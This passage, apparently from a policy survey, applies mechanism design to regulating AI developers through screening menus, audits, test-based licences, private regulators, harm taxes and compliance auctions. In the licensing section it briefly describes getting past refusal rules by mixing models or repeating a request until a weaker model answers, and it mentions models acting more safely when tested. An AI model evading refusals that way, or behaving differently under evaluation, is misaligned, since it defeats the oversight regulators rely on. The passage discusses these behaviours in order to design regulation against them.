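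With only a handful of frontier developers, the corner may contain one company or none, so a small cut in payment would cause either one company to drop out or none. Armstrong's argument therefore suits a regulator of the hundreds of firms that adapt and deploy AI systems better than a regulator of the few firms that train the largest models.

The effect of excluding a developer depends on what happens outside the scheme. An excluded buyer goes without the product, but a developer excluded from a subsidy scheme can keep releasing models with whatever safety work it would have done anyway, so the harm remains. Under a licensing scheme, an excluded developer is not allowed to release its model, which removes both the danger and the product. A milder possibility, closer to Rochet and Choné's reading of their own result, is that these developers follow a default rule and gain nothing from the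 menu. Armstrong's calculation assigns an excluded type a value of zero, which is far too optimistic for a high-need developer that carries on outside a voluntary scheme.

### Combining two traits into one number

Sometimes two traits affect a developer's choices only through a single combination, such as their sum. In the earlier example of a package with one unit of testing and one of security, only the total cost mattered. In such cases, the regulator can rank developers by that one number and use the simpler theory for a single trait.

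Lewis and Sappington (1988), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand and Cost Functions*, tried this approach for a firm that knows both its demand and its costs. The regulator sees the firm's price but not how much it sells, and pays a subsidy T(p) that depends on the price p. If customers buy d − p units and each unit costs c, the firm's profit is

(d − p)(p − c) + T(p) = (d + c)·p − p² − d·c + T(p)

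The firm's choice of price depends on d and c only through their sum, d + c, because only the terms that contain p affect that choice. Firms with the same sum therefore choose the same price, however they differ otherwise. In Lewis and Sappington's solution, some firms charge less than their marginal cost, which never happens when only costs are hidden.

Armstrong showed in 1999 that their solution could not be right. Araujo, Calagua and Vieira (2018), in *Bidimensional Adverse Selection*, suspect that one of the mistakes was neglecting the participation constraint. The term d·c affects whether the firm breaks even, but not which price it chooses. A firm with d = 6 and c = 2 and one with d = 5 and c = 3 always choose the same price, yet the first earns 3 more at every price. A subsidy just large enough to keep the first in business would be too small to keep the second.

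Armstrong thought the regulator should exclude some firms in this model too, but he could not solve the example exactly. His general argument required a convex set of types, and his change of variables produced a non-convex one, so the argument did not strictly apply. Blackorby and Szalay (2008), in *Regulating a Monopolist with unknown costs and unknown quality capacity*, nevertheless describe exclusion as established.

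Araujo and colleagues then solved the example by computer. They allowed 51 values of each trait, which creates about 6.8 million honesty conditions, and found a way to reduce these to roughly 130,000. In all three versions they tried, it appeared optimal to exclude no firm and to have almost every firm charge more than its marginal cost. Firms with a high enough sum of the two traits all charged the same price. This is good evidence against Armstrong's conjecture for this example, but three numerical cases don't settle the general question. According to Blackorby and Szalay, Armstrong confirmed that pricing below marginal cost can be optimal when each trait takes only two values.

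For AI, a combined number would have to predict both which option a developer chooses and whether it stays in business. A rich company that loses a lot from delay and a start-up with expensive testers might test a model for the same length of time before release, but only the start-up might be close to giving up. A regulator that ranked developers by testing time alone would miss this difference.

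### When nobody gains by hiding capability

Blackorby and Szalay doubt that a regulator would be unable to see how much a firm sells, so in their model the regulator observes both quantity and quality. As in Szalay's 2009 model, the firm hides its costs and its quality limit, and it can understate that limit but not exaggerate it. Under the right conditions, the regulator can offer a separate menu for each limit, and every firm picks the menu for its own limit. No firm is excluded, and none sells below marginal cost.

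Truthful self-selection depends on three conditions. Customers must value extra quantity more when quality is higher. Firms with a higher quality limit must, if anything, tend to have higher costs, a strong form of positive association called *affiliation*. The cost of providing quality must also be unrelated to the hidden cost trait. The first two conditions lead the regulator to ask for more output from high-quality firms. Because a low-cost firm earns more rent when its menu involves more output, a firm that hid its quality would give up rent.

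Suppose the four developers have needs of 0.6 or 0.2 and unit costs of 1 or 2, and a developer can claim high need only if its model passes a test of dangerous capabilities. The regulator then offers the two menus it would use if it knew each developer's need. Cheap-high earns $4 million from the high-need menu, but would earn only $0.44 million if it failed the test on purpose. Cheap-low would prefer the high-need menu but cannot pass the test. The regulator's average payoff is 13.33, the same as if need were public, compared with 12.75 without the test.

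This would fail if most capable developers had low safety costs. Suppose 90% of capable developers have low costs, but only 10% of less capable ones do. To save rent, the regulator would cut the safety work of capable, high-cost developers to about 0.3 units, while less capable, high-cost developers would do about 0.9. A capable, low-cost developer would then earn $0.3 million by being honest and $0.9 million by hiding its capability. There is weak evidence that capable closed developers have higher safety costs, which would make this failure less likely, but the same pattern reduces what a menu can achieve when there is no such test.

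The argument also requires that a developer have no other reason to look weak. If failing the test brought lighter duties under other laws, a small loss of rent might not deter a developer from failing on purpose.

Blackorby and Szalay (2007) give conditions under which the best scheme separates every type, the opposite of Rochet and Choné's result. One trait must again be impossible to exaggerate, and the two traits must be affiliated. A firm that understates its quality limit then earns exactly what a firm with that lower limit and the same costs would earn. If the lower-limit firm has no reason to lie about its costs, the understating firm gains nothing extra by lying about its costs too. The regulator therefore needs to check only lies about one trait at a time, which for the four developers means six misreports instead of twelve.

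Full separation also requires that, at each level of capability, the share of developers below a given cost, divided by the density of developers at that cost, does not fall as cost rises. AI developers may well violate this condition. If they form a cluster of experienced companies and a cluster of start-ups with few in between, the ratio rises in the gap and then falls at the second cluster. The regulator might then have to pool some levels of cost even if it could separate levels of capability.

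### Burdens that serve no other purpose

A regulator could also screen developers with requirements that do not themselves prevent harm, such as long forms or an empty waiting period. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2025) uses Joseph Stiglitz's example of an insurer that moves to the fifth floor of a building without a lift so that only people with strong hearts apply. The stairs can help the insurer because high-risk customers find them harder to climb. A queue would not help if high-risk customers had more time to wait because they were more often unemployed.

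Yang proves that such burdens add nothing under two conditions. First, the types that gain most from the productive part of the contract must also tend to find the burden easier. For AI, this means that developers with lower safety costs also tend to find the forms or the waiting easier. Second, if a larger amount of the productive activity is worthwhile for one type, it must also be worthwhile for every type that values the activity more. For AI, this means that if extra safety work is worthwhile at one developer, it is also worthwhile at any developer that can do it more cheaply.

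When the regulator knew need but not cost, it paid costly-high $8 million for 4 units and left cheap-high a profit of $4 million. Suppose it adds an empty waiting period to costly-high's option. If waiting costs cheap-high $2 million and costly-high $0.5 million, the regulator must pay costly-high an extra $0.5 million, but cheap-high's profit falls by $1.5 million. If waiting instead costs cheap-high $0.5 million and costly-high $2 million, the regulator must pay costly-high an extra $2 million, and cheap-high's profit rises by $1.5 million.

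The second case seems more likely. Safety cost includes the cost of delay, so developers with low safety costs probably lose less by waiting. An experienced safety team should also find the forms easier to complete. Yang's first condition therefore looks plausible for AI, and regulators have a reason not to defend red tape as a way of learning about developers.

The second condition is more doubtful because need varies. Suppose there are only two developers: costly-high, with a need of 0.6 and a unit cost of 2, and cheap-low, with a need of 0.1 and a unit cost of 1. Extra work is often worthwhile only at costly-high, even though cheap-low can do it for half the price. With fixed payments, the regulator does best by buying about 3.1 units from each, for a payoff of 6.1. Suppose instead that it buys 4 units from costly-high for $8 million and 1 unit from cheap-low for $5 million, and requires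 anyone who wants the smaller option to complete a form. If the form costs cheap-low almost nothing and costly-high $3 million, both choose the right option and the payoff rises to 6.5. Cheap-low finds the form easier, as the first condition requires, and the form is still useful. A better capability test would probably separate the two developers with less waste.

### When nobody knows how the traits are related

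Most of these results depend on whether the traits rise together, and AI regulators know little about that. Gabriel Carroll's 2017 work on robust screening covers a principal that knows how common each value of each trait is, but nothing about how the traits are related. If the principal judges a scheme by its result under the worst possible relationship between the traits, the best scheme screens each trait separately.

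Testing and security illustrate part of the reason. If the regulator offers separate menus for testing and security, a developer's choice from either one depends only on its cost for that measure, so the regulator's average payoff is the same however the two costs are related. A scheme that linked the two might do better under some relationships, but Carroll shows that no linked scheme can guarantee a higher average payoff.

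The result holds only if each trait affects a separate activity and the payoffs from those activities add up. That may be roughly true of testing for dangerous knowledge and testing for bias. It is less true of safeguards against misuse and security against theft, because a thief who copies the model can remove the safeguards. The result also doesn't cover need and safety cost for a single kind of safety work, because both traits affect the same decision about how much to do. The regulator still has to find out, at least roughly, whether the developers with the greatest need for that work also have the highest costs.

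## Can reporting requirements make developers reveal what they know?

A regulator can infer a developer's type from its choice on a menu, but it could also ask the developer directly. When the standard was graded by self-reported need, all four developers claimed low need, because that answer meant 1.33 units of work instead of 4. A duty to report therefore reveals little by itself when a developer's answer can increase its burden.

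The regulator could promise not to act on what developers report. Developers who believed this would have no reason to lie, but they might doubt it, because a regulator that learned which companies have the most dangerous models would probably use that information when it next wrote rules. It could instead tie burdens to facts that somebody already checks, as California's SB 53 does by basing its stricter tier on revenue, but revenue is only a rough guide to which developers need stricter rules.

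A duty to report dangerous findings gives a developer a reason not to look for them. A company that never tests its model for knowledge of chemical weapons can truthfully report that it has found none. A regulator that wants such reports has to require the tests as well.

### What an audit has to achieve

Audits, combined with penalties for false statements, give a report some force. A developer that cares only about its average profit will tell the truth if

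G ≤ p·F

where G is what it would gain from a false report, p is the chance that an audit exposes the lie, and F is the penalty.

The gain from misreporting need differs a good deal across the four developers. In the first version of the example, need is 6 or 2 and q units of work cost c·q²/2, with c equal to 1 or 2 and money in millions of dollars. Under the graded standard, cheap-high spends 8 on 4 units if it reports high need and 0.9 on 1.33 units if it reports low need, so it gains 7.1 by claiming low need. Costly-high gains twice as much because the same work costs it twice as much. A subsidy of 6 or 2 per unit, graded by reported need, reverses the incentive, so high-need developers tell the truth and low-need ones exaggerate their need.

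Gains from a false report, and the smallest penalty that deters it if audits expose one lie in ten, in millions of dollars:

| Developer | Gain from claiming low need under the standard | Penalty needed | Gain from claiming high need under the subsidy | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-high | 7.1 | 71 | none | none |
| Costly-high | 14.2 | 142 | none | none |
| Cheap-low | none | none | 16 | 160 |
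| Costly-low | none | none | 8 | 80 |

The regulator can therefore save effort by auditing only reports of low need under the standard and only reports of high need under the subsidy.

An audit can be useful even if it doesn't deter every developer from lying. With a penalty of $100 million, the high-capability developer with low safety costs (cheap-high) reports honestly under the standard, while the one with high safety costs (costly-high) still lies. The average gain to society is then 6.2, compared with 6.7 if both were honest and 4.0 if both lied. Most of the benefit comes from cheap-high, whose extra work is worth the most.

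A developer cannot pay more than it owns, which limits how far a regulator can save on auditors by auditing rarely and setting a very large penalty. If costly-high were a start-up with $50 million, audits would have to catch at least 28% of lies. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability f, the condition becomes G ≤ (p − f)·F. With f at 2% and p at 10%, the penalty needed to deter costly-high from lying rises to $178 million, and each honest low-need developer can expect to lose $3.6 million to false accusations, twice what costly-low spends on the required work.

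The chance of detection also depends on whether a developer overstates or understates its model's capability. Capability is easier to hide than to fake, so audits will catch most false claims of high capability but miss many false claims of low capability. If audits caught 90% of exaggerated claims, a penalty of $18 million would deter the cheap-low developer from exaggerating under the subsidy. The regulator might need no penalty if it paid the higher rate only after the model had demonstrated the claimed abilities. Reporting requirements should therefore work better when developers receive money for reporting high capability than when they take on extra duties for it.

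The same logic applies to the bet described earlier, which paid developers if their safety work proved necessary and charged them if it didn't. A reward tied to later evidence discourages false reports as a penalty would, but nobody has to prove that the developer lied.

The regulator also needs to check reports of safety cost. When it offered first-best amounts at cost, a cheap-high developer could gain $9 million by posing as costly-high. If an audit of payrolls and computing bills exposed half of such lies, a penalty of $18 million would be enough to deter them. But those records would not show the cost of delaying a release, which is probably a large part of safety cost at the frontier.

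### Licences that depend on test results

The regulator can also drop the written statement and let developers stake money on their test results. Singh and colleagues take this approach. They define a developer's type as the distribution of its test evidence, and their regulator cares about type only in this sense. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each specifying how much a developer may earn for every possible set of test results, from nothing up to a market cap, R. A developer pays a fee, C, to enter the market and picks its licence before anyone sees the results.

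The menu of licences should meet two conditions. *Obedience* means that non-compliant developers stay out because they don't expect to earn more than the fee from any licence. *Feasibility* means that every compliant developer enters because it expects to earn more than the fee from at least one licence. Singh and colleagues call meeting both conditions the perfect market outcome.

The simplest licence pays R to a developer that passes a test and nothing to one that fails. A non-compliant developer enters if R times its chance of passing by luck exceeds the fee, C. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the chance of a false pass must be no more than 6% to keep that developer out. At 10%, it would pay 15 for an expected return of 25. The test must therefore be stricter when more money is at stake. A conventional error rate of 5% is too lax once the market is worth more than twenty times the fee.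 The market for a leading AI model would surely be worth that much if the fee resembled an ordinary licence charge.

A test can also be too strict. Singh and colleagues simulated a test that checks whether a simple statistical model uses a forbidden attribute, with a fee equal to 15% of the cap. When they made false passes very rare, compliant models passed less than 15% of the time, so their owners chose not to participate either.

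Rare failures make this trade-off harder. Suppose the rule requires a model to give dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts, and a developer passes if its model has no failures during testing. To keep false passes to 6%, the regulator would need about 28,000 independent questions. A model that fails only once in 100,000 attempts would then pass about three quarters of the time.

Developers can propose their own licences, so the regulator doesn't have to design one for each of them. If some menu of licences meets both conditions, adding another does no harm as long as no non-compliant developer could profit from it. The regulator therefore only has to check proposed licences for obedience, and each developer has to find a licence that its system can satisfy.

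One kind of licence works like a series of bets. Suppose a model must refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests. The licence is initially worth 15, the same as the fee. Each refusal raises its value by 20% and each failure cuts it by 60%, up to a cap of 250. If the model refuses exactly 75% of requests, the average change is zero, so its developer cannot expect to earn more than the fee, however long the test lasts. If the model refuses 90%, the licence gains 12% per question on average and typically reaches the cap after about 40 questions. The developer chooses the size of the bets. A confident developer will choose larger ones, so the regulator can learn something from this choice about how good the developer thinks its model is.

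### When such licences can exist

The main theorem of Singh and colleagues is that a menu achieving both obedience and feasibility exists if and only if the set of all distributions of evidence that break the rule is closed and convex (a *credal set*). Convex here means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

A developer can combine two models that each fail a rule into a service that complies with it. Suppose the rule requires refusing more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses all of the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking ones, and Model B does the reverse. If the developer sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the service refuses 80% of both kinds and complies with the rule.

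Now suppose a licence is worth 12 on average to a developer running A and 14 to one running B. It is worth 13 to a developer running the mixture, because the expected value of a licence under a mixture is the average of its values under the two models. With a fee of 15, a menu that keeps out developers running A or B must therefore also keep out those running the mixture, even though the mixture complies. If the regulator adds a licence worth more than 15 to a developer running the mixture, it must also be worth more than 15 to a developer running A or to one running B, so a developer with a failing model will buy it. The regulator cannot have both obedience and feasibility unless its rule classifies the mixture as failing.

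The set of non-compliant systems must be closed, which matters for borderline cases. If a series of non-compliant systems approaches a limit, and none of them can earn more than the fee, a system exactly at the limit cannot earn more either. The rule therefore has to fail a model that is exactly on the threshold, so it can require "more than 75%" but not "at least 75%".

Singh and colleagues prove the other direction using a standard result from geometry, that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. This means that for each compliant system, there is a way to score the evidence that gives it a higher average score than every non-compliant system. The regulator shifts and shrinks the score so that the best non-compliant system earns exactly the fee, the compliant system earns more than the fee, and nobody earns more than the cap. A menu with one such licence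 for each possible compliant system meets both conditions.

Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way for a developer to get around a rule without improving its models. Whether mixing does harm depends on what the rule is for. If model A serves one group of patients badly and model B serves another badly, mixing them helps the worst-served group. Mixing is a poor defence against misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack can repeat the request until it reaches the weaker model. AISI's testers got past some of DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals in much the same way.

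### The trouble with checklists

Under many regulations, a firm must meet every requirement on a list. The set of failing systems is then the union of those that fail the biology requirement and those that fail the hacking requirement. Each of these sets may be convex, but their union usually isn't, which is why A and B could combine to pass. Rules about a system's accuracy for its worst-served group have the same problem, because they are checklists with one item per group. A threshold on a single average, such as the overall refusal rate, doesn't have this problem.

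One fix is to fail every system that could be a mixture of failing systems. In the example, a developer would then pass only if its refusal rates for biology and hacking averaged more than 87.5%. A developer with one honest model that refused 85% of both would fail, although it met both original requirements. This rule excludes half of the range of scores that comply with the checklist, and longer checklists exclude more. With ten items, each with a 75% threshold, the average would have to exceed 97.5%, so a model that scored 97% on every item would fail.

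The other repair is to replace the checklist with a measure that doesn't have this problem, such as a weighted average across groups instead of accuracy for the worst group. The drawback is that strength in one area can then make up for weakness in another. If the regulator required an average refusal rate above 75%, a model that refused every biology request but only 51% of hacking requests would pass. Raising the threshold to 87.5% would exclude that model, but this would be the first repair again, with the same burden on honest developers.

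Long tests can reduce the problem, at least when the answers are independent. A regulator that sees thousands of answers from the mixed service can estimate its refusal rates for biology and hacking separately, and can tell it apart from both A and B. The problem then mainly affects systems close to a threshold. The theorem is more restrictive because it lets a developer choose any distribution of evidence, including one in which a single coin toss decides which model takes the whole test. A regulator could also fail A and B individually if it could identify the model behind each answer, but Singh and colleagues assume that it sees only the finished service.

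### What the experiments cover

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments, none of which tests the safety of a frontier model. The experiment on mixing has three possible outcomes and three prohibited distributions over them: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A developer picks one of the three distributions at random each time, so every outcome has a probability of one third. A naive regulator that compares the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately ends up granting a profitable licence, while a regulator that also prohibits the mixtures does not. This confirms the theorem in a case built to illustrate it, but provides no evidence that companies behave this way.

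Another experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant developer trained its model normally, while the compliant one used a method that concentrates on whichever group of images the model handles worst. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, and after 300 images to set the baseline, the compliant developer's licence grew to the cap while the other's never recovered the fee. The difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The two models performed similarly on easy images, so a test without enough hard cases would not have told them apart.

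The regulator in this experiment already knew what the offending model looked like, because it had defined the prohibited set as mixtures of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing. A regulator of frontier AI often lacks this advantage, because it has to look for dangers that nobody has yet described.

The fairness experiment needs no explicit list of prohibited systems. Its rule requires a system's rates of favourable predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6, which is very loose, since rates of 10% and 65% would pass. The licence grows or shrinks depending on the difference between the predictions for one randomly chosen member of each group. This measure overstates the gap between the groups. With favourable rates of 10% and 60%, for example, the gap is 0.5 but the measure averages 0.58, so the licence hardly grows. Developers began to take part only when their gap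 was 0.45 or less, so the scheme kept out some compliant developers as well as the non-compliant ones it was meant to exclude.

Outside the laboratory, the scheme depends on developers that understand their own systems and care only about average profit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may avoid risk, make mistakes or coordinate, and that shifting the burden of proof may favour well-funded incumbents. A start-up that could not afford to lose the fee might stay out despite having a safe model. The scheme also assumes that a system behaves the same in testing as in use, so it does not catch a model that acts more safely when tested.

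Even where it works, the scheme reveals only whether a developer meets the rule. The model does not include safety cost, so the scheme cannot distinguish a high-capability developer with low safety costs from one with high safety costs if their systems produce the same evidence. The regulator would still have to learn their costs from a menu or an audit.

### Owning up for a smaller fine

A regulator may want to know about a developer's past conduct, such as whether it skipped a required test or let someone steal its model. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which offenders face some chance of a penalty. They find that self-reporting saves the authorities money, because they don't have to detect people who come forward, and reduces offenders' risk, because a certain penalty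 replaces an uncertain one.

Suppose the fine for concealing the theft of a model is $100 million and the regulator detects one case in ten. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $10 million. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to developers that report a theft themselves, they will report it. They still have almost as much reason to guard the model, because a theft costs them about $10 million in fines either way. The regulator learns of every theft instead of a tenth of them, and can concentrate its investigators on companies that have reported nothing.

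The reduction for voluntary reporting has to be large. If a regulator cut the fine by only 20%, developers would pay $80 million for certain by reporting but $10 million on average by concealing, so few would report. To raise the fine for voluntary reports without discouraging them, the regulator would have to detect more of the concealed cases.

A report may also have consequences that the regulator doesn't control, such as lawsuits or lost customers. If publicity costs the developer L whenever the theft is reported or discovered, it will report only if the reduced fine is at most p·F − (1 − p)·L. With L at $5 million, the reduced fine can be at most $5.5 million. With L at $12 million, even a fine of zero is not enough, and the regulator would have to pay for reports or keep them confidential. Confidentiality can keep other developers from learning from the incident.

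This approach suits incidents better than it suits need or safety cost. A developer knows about a theft and can describe it, whereas need is partly a forecast. Having a powerful model is also not a violation, so the regulator has no fine to reduce and can only lighten the consequences of admitting to it.

### Who should do the checking?

Audits and licences both need somebody who can test an advanced model. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can do this well on their own, and they object to leaving it to industry because many of the choices involve public values. They propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the outcomes that the private regulators must achieve, and the regulators would work out how. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

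AI companies could switch between private regulators, which would compete on price and convenience. Each regulator must meet the government's targets to keep its licence, which is meant to stop them from competing on how strict they are. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investment into better testing methods. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company could satisfy several governments through one regulator without those governments agreeing on common rules.

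The proposal's most developed example is testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer would need a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would judge licence applicants by the general principle that their tests should justify high confidence that such misuse is not possible. The group would review the companies often and add more specific measures as it learned. Organisations such as METR might apply for licences.

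The audit inequality suggests that a developer with something to hide would prefer a private regulator that is unlikely to detect it, and a private regulator that wants customers has a reason to oblige. Hadfield and Clark recognise this risk and cite two precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies faced no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for mistakes. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the company properly.

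They also warn that competition among private regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several customers and a real risk of losing them. This is a serious problem at the frontier, where there are only a few developers and losing one could put a private regulator out of business. The proposal seems better suited to the many companies that use AI in banking, hiring or driving. In their example, the government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 such firms.

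### How to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a formal model to study an earlier version of this proposal. A thorough private regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies, but being thorough costs 1 more than being careless, which catches none. AI companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to be safe. Regulators and companies tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the model tracks what they do in the long run.

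The government can pay a *bounty*, which rewards a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Or it can offer what Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*, which pay every regulator but take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's net payoff when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
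|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies adapt. Once they behave safely under thorough regulators, those regulators have nobody to catch and earn no bounties to cover the cost of being thorough. The regulators then become careless, and the companies become unsafe again. With these numbers, the bounty doesn't cover the cost of thoroughness even when every company is unsafe. A bounty of 2 would cover it, but only until the companies started behaving safely.

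Vigilant incentives make it worthwhile for regulators to be thorough when companies adapt in this way. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1. If careless regulators caught 30% of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.10. This is because a regulator in the model keeps its payment when it catches both of two competing companies, and a careless regulator would catch both 9% of the time.

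The scheme doesn't make every regulator thorough. If companies are safe regardless, a careless regulator collects the payment without doing any work, and standards fall. If companies are always unsafe, even a thorough regulator loses its payment too often to cover its costs. A payment above 2.8 would fix that, but it would also keep regulators thorough where the risks were too small to justify slowing companies down.

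Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that does the testing itself and catches the same 60%. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies in cases where society would prefer them to take the risk. Private regulators slow companies less in these cases because they stop investing when they cannot influence them. But Bova and colleagues find that this overregulation is no longer an important concern when AI could do great harm to outsiders. This weakens the case for private regulators for catastrophic risk, where governments most want help with testing.

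All companies in the model have the same safety cost, so it cannot show whether a private regulator would treat costly-high developers differently from cheap-high ones. It also assumes that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If the government discovered only a quarter of these failures, a careless regulator would usually keep its payment, and the payment needed to make thoroughness worthwhile would rise from 1 to 4. The government would need much of the expertise it is trying to buy in order to discover most of these failures.

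## How should taxes, subsidies and prizes be designed?

The audits and bets described so far assume that a developer knows more than the regulator about how dangerous its systems are. But before release, nobody may know, and the developer and the regulator may just disagree. In that case, a tax on the harm a model causes has the same weakness as liability, because it restrains the most optimistic developers least.

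### Taxing harm when nobody knows the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer over two periods. In the first, the developer can sell its model to everyone or only to a limited group ("beta testing"). The more people use the model, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer sells the model widely or withdraws it. The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the rest of society, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is. Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's beliefs.

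A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a model is worth $100 million per period to its users, and the developer collects all of that value as revenue. The model is either harmless or does $400 million of harm per period if everyone uses it. If fewer people use it, any harm is proportionally smaller. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is harmful. Selling it to a share x of users in the first period has a probability √x of revealing whether it is harmful.

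By the regulator's estimate, an immediate full release would do $160 million of expected harm for $100 million of benefit, a loss of $60 million. A test on a share x of users therefore costs 60x. With probability 0.6·√x, the test shows that the model is harmless, and a full release in the second period then gains $100 million. If the model turns out to be harmful, or the test reveals nothing, the developer should withdraw it. The expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

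60√x − 60x

which is largest when a quarter of users take part in the test. The gain is then $15 million.

Now suppose the regulator taxes realised harm, so the developer pays afterwards for any damage its model does. A developer that agrees with the regulator about the risk faces the same calculation and tests on a quarter of users. But a developer that thinks the chance of harm is only 10% expects a full release to earn $100 million and incur $40 million in tax, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

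The regulator could instead tax expected harm, using its own estimate. It would charge $160 million for a full release of the untested model and nothing once a test showed that the model was harmless. The optimistic developer would no longer release the model immediately, but it would still test on too many people. It thinks a conclusive test has a 90% chance of showing that the model is harmless, so it would overvalue the information and test on 56% of users.

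A higher first-period tax can correct this. If the regulator charges the optimist at a rate of $190 million for a full release, the optimist also tests on a quarter of users. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that suitably corrected taxes reach the social optimum when the regulator knows what each developer believes. If the regulator has to ask developers what they believe, every developer claims to be as worried as the regulator, because worried developers pay the lower rate.

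A regulator that can set only one rate has to compromise. If half of developers are optimists and half agree with the regulator, the best rate is $178 million.

Share of users who get the model in the first period, and society's average gain in millions of dollars:

| Policy | Developer that agrees with the regulator | Optimistic developer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100% | 100% | −120 |
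| Tax on realised harm | 25% | 100% | 7.5 |
| Tax on expected harm | 25% | 56% | 13.1 |
| Best single tax rate | 15% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Two-stage rule | 25% | 25% | 15 |

### A limited release, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend the two-stage rule in the last row. In the first stage, the regulator permits a full release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm. Otherwise, it caps the number of users at the best size for a test. In the second stage, it repeats the comparison using the test results, and either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

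This works without any information about developers' beliefs because every developer in the model wants to sell to more people than the regulator would like. Even a developer that agrees with the regulator about the risk ignores most of the harm to others. Each developer therefore sells exactly as much as the cap allows, whatever it believes.

A tax can achieve the same result as the cap if it confiscates the revenue of any developer that chooses a different number of users, but such a tax is effectively a cap. In the example, the best ordinary tax comes close, at 14.4 out of 15. The larger benefit comes from stopping the sale of models that fail the test, which a tax can do by taking all their revenue. The cap's main practical advantage is that the regulator doesn't need to know how many developers are optimists or how optimistic they are.

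The cap also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. If a tax on realised harm cannot exceed the revenue for the period, a developer that agrees with the regulator expects to lose only 40% of its revenue, so it releases the model at once.

The rule makes strong assumptions about testing. It assumes that the results are public, so a developer cannot hide them. It also assumes that harm during the test differs from long-run harm only by random noise that averages zero, so a test doesn't systematically miss slow-growing problems. The test need not remove all uncertainty, but the small group of users in it must be representative of everyone else. These assumptions would not hold if AI models behaved better when tested, or if a developer saw the results first and reported only some of them.

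Harm in the model also rises in proportion to the number of users, so a test on 1% of them does 1% of the harm. This assumption may be reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but it is much less so for help with biological weapons, where one user could cause a catastrophe. Having hired experts probe the system under supervision would be safer, but Guerreiro and colleagues leave such tests out for simplicity. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real case of limiting access in order to learn about risks.

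The second stage is useful only if the developer can withdraw the model. If it can't, the rule reduces to a single decision, which is to permit the release if its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm and forbid it otherwise. This applies to open-weight models, since nobody can recall published weights. Their developers could still run the first stage on their own servers before publishing the weights.

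The regulator must also know what each model is worth. If the model in the example were worth $110 million per period instead of $100 million, the best test would cover 44% of users, not 25%. A tax on realised harm leaves that calculation to the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that such taxes perform well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them only slightly and can pay. Their own rule deals with disagreement but not with differences in safety cost, which their model leaves out.

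### An auction for safer models

A cap gives developers no reason to make a model safer than it has to be. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction that would give them one. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, measured on a single scale, and a premium such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer's bid is the money it then spends on making its model compliant. The developer can't get this money back if its model fails, which makes this an all-pay auction.

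The regulator bars models that fall below the threshold and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may deploy their models, but only the one with the more compliant model gets the premium. Random pairing can be unfair, because the second-best model may be paired with the best one and win nothing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and splitting the premium according to how often each model wins, or basing it on each model's rank.

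With a threshold alone, developers do the minimum, since doing more earns them nothing. With the premium, a developer that values it at v spends an extra

v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where F(z) is the share of developers that value the premium at less than z. If these values are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, the formula becomes v²/20 in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $10 million spends an extra $5 million, and one that values it at $4 million spends an extra $0.8 million. The second developer has only a 40% chance of winning, so it can expect $1.6 million from the premium. With values spread in this way, every developer spends half of what it can expect to win and keeps the other half, on average, as profit.

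Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15% in simulations where developers' values follow either a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. The 20% figure does not measure harm averted. The gain in participation almost disappears when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

The baseline is a threshold with no premium, so some of the improvement must come from offering developers more, whether or not they compete for it. A better test would compare the auction with a scheme that gave the same total reward to every developer that met the threshold.

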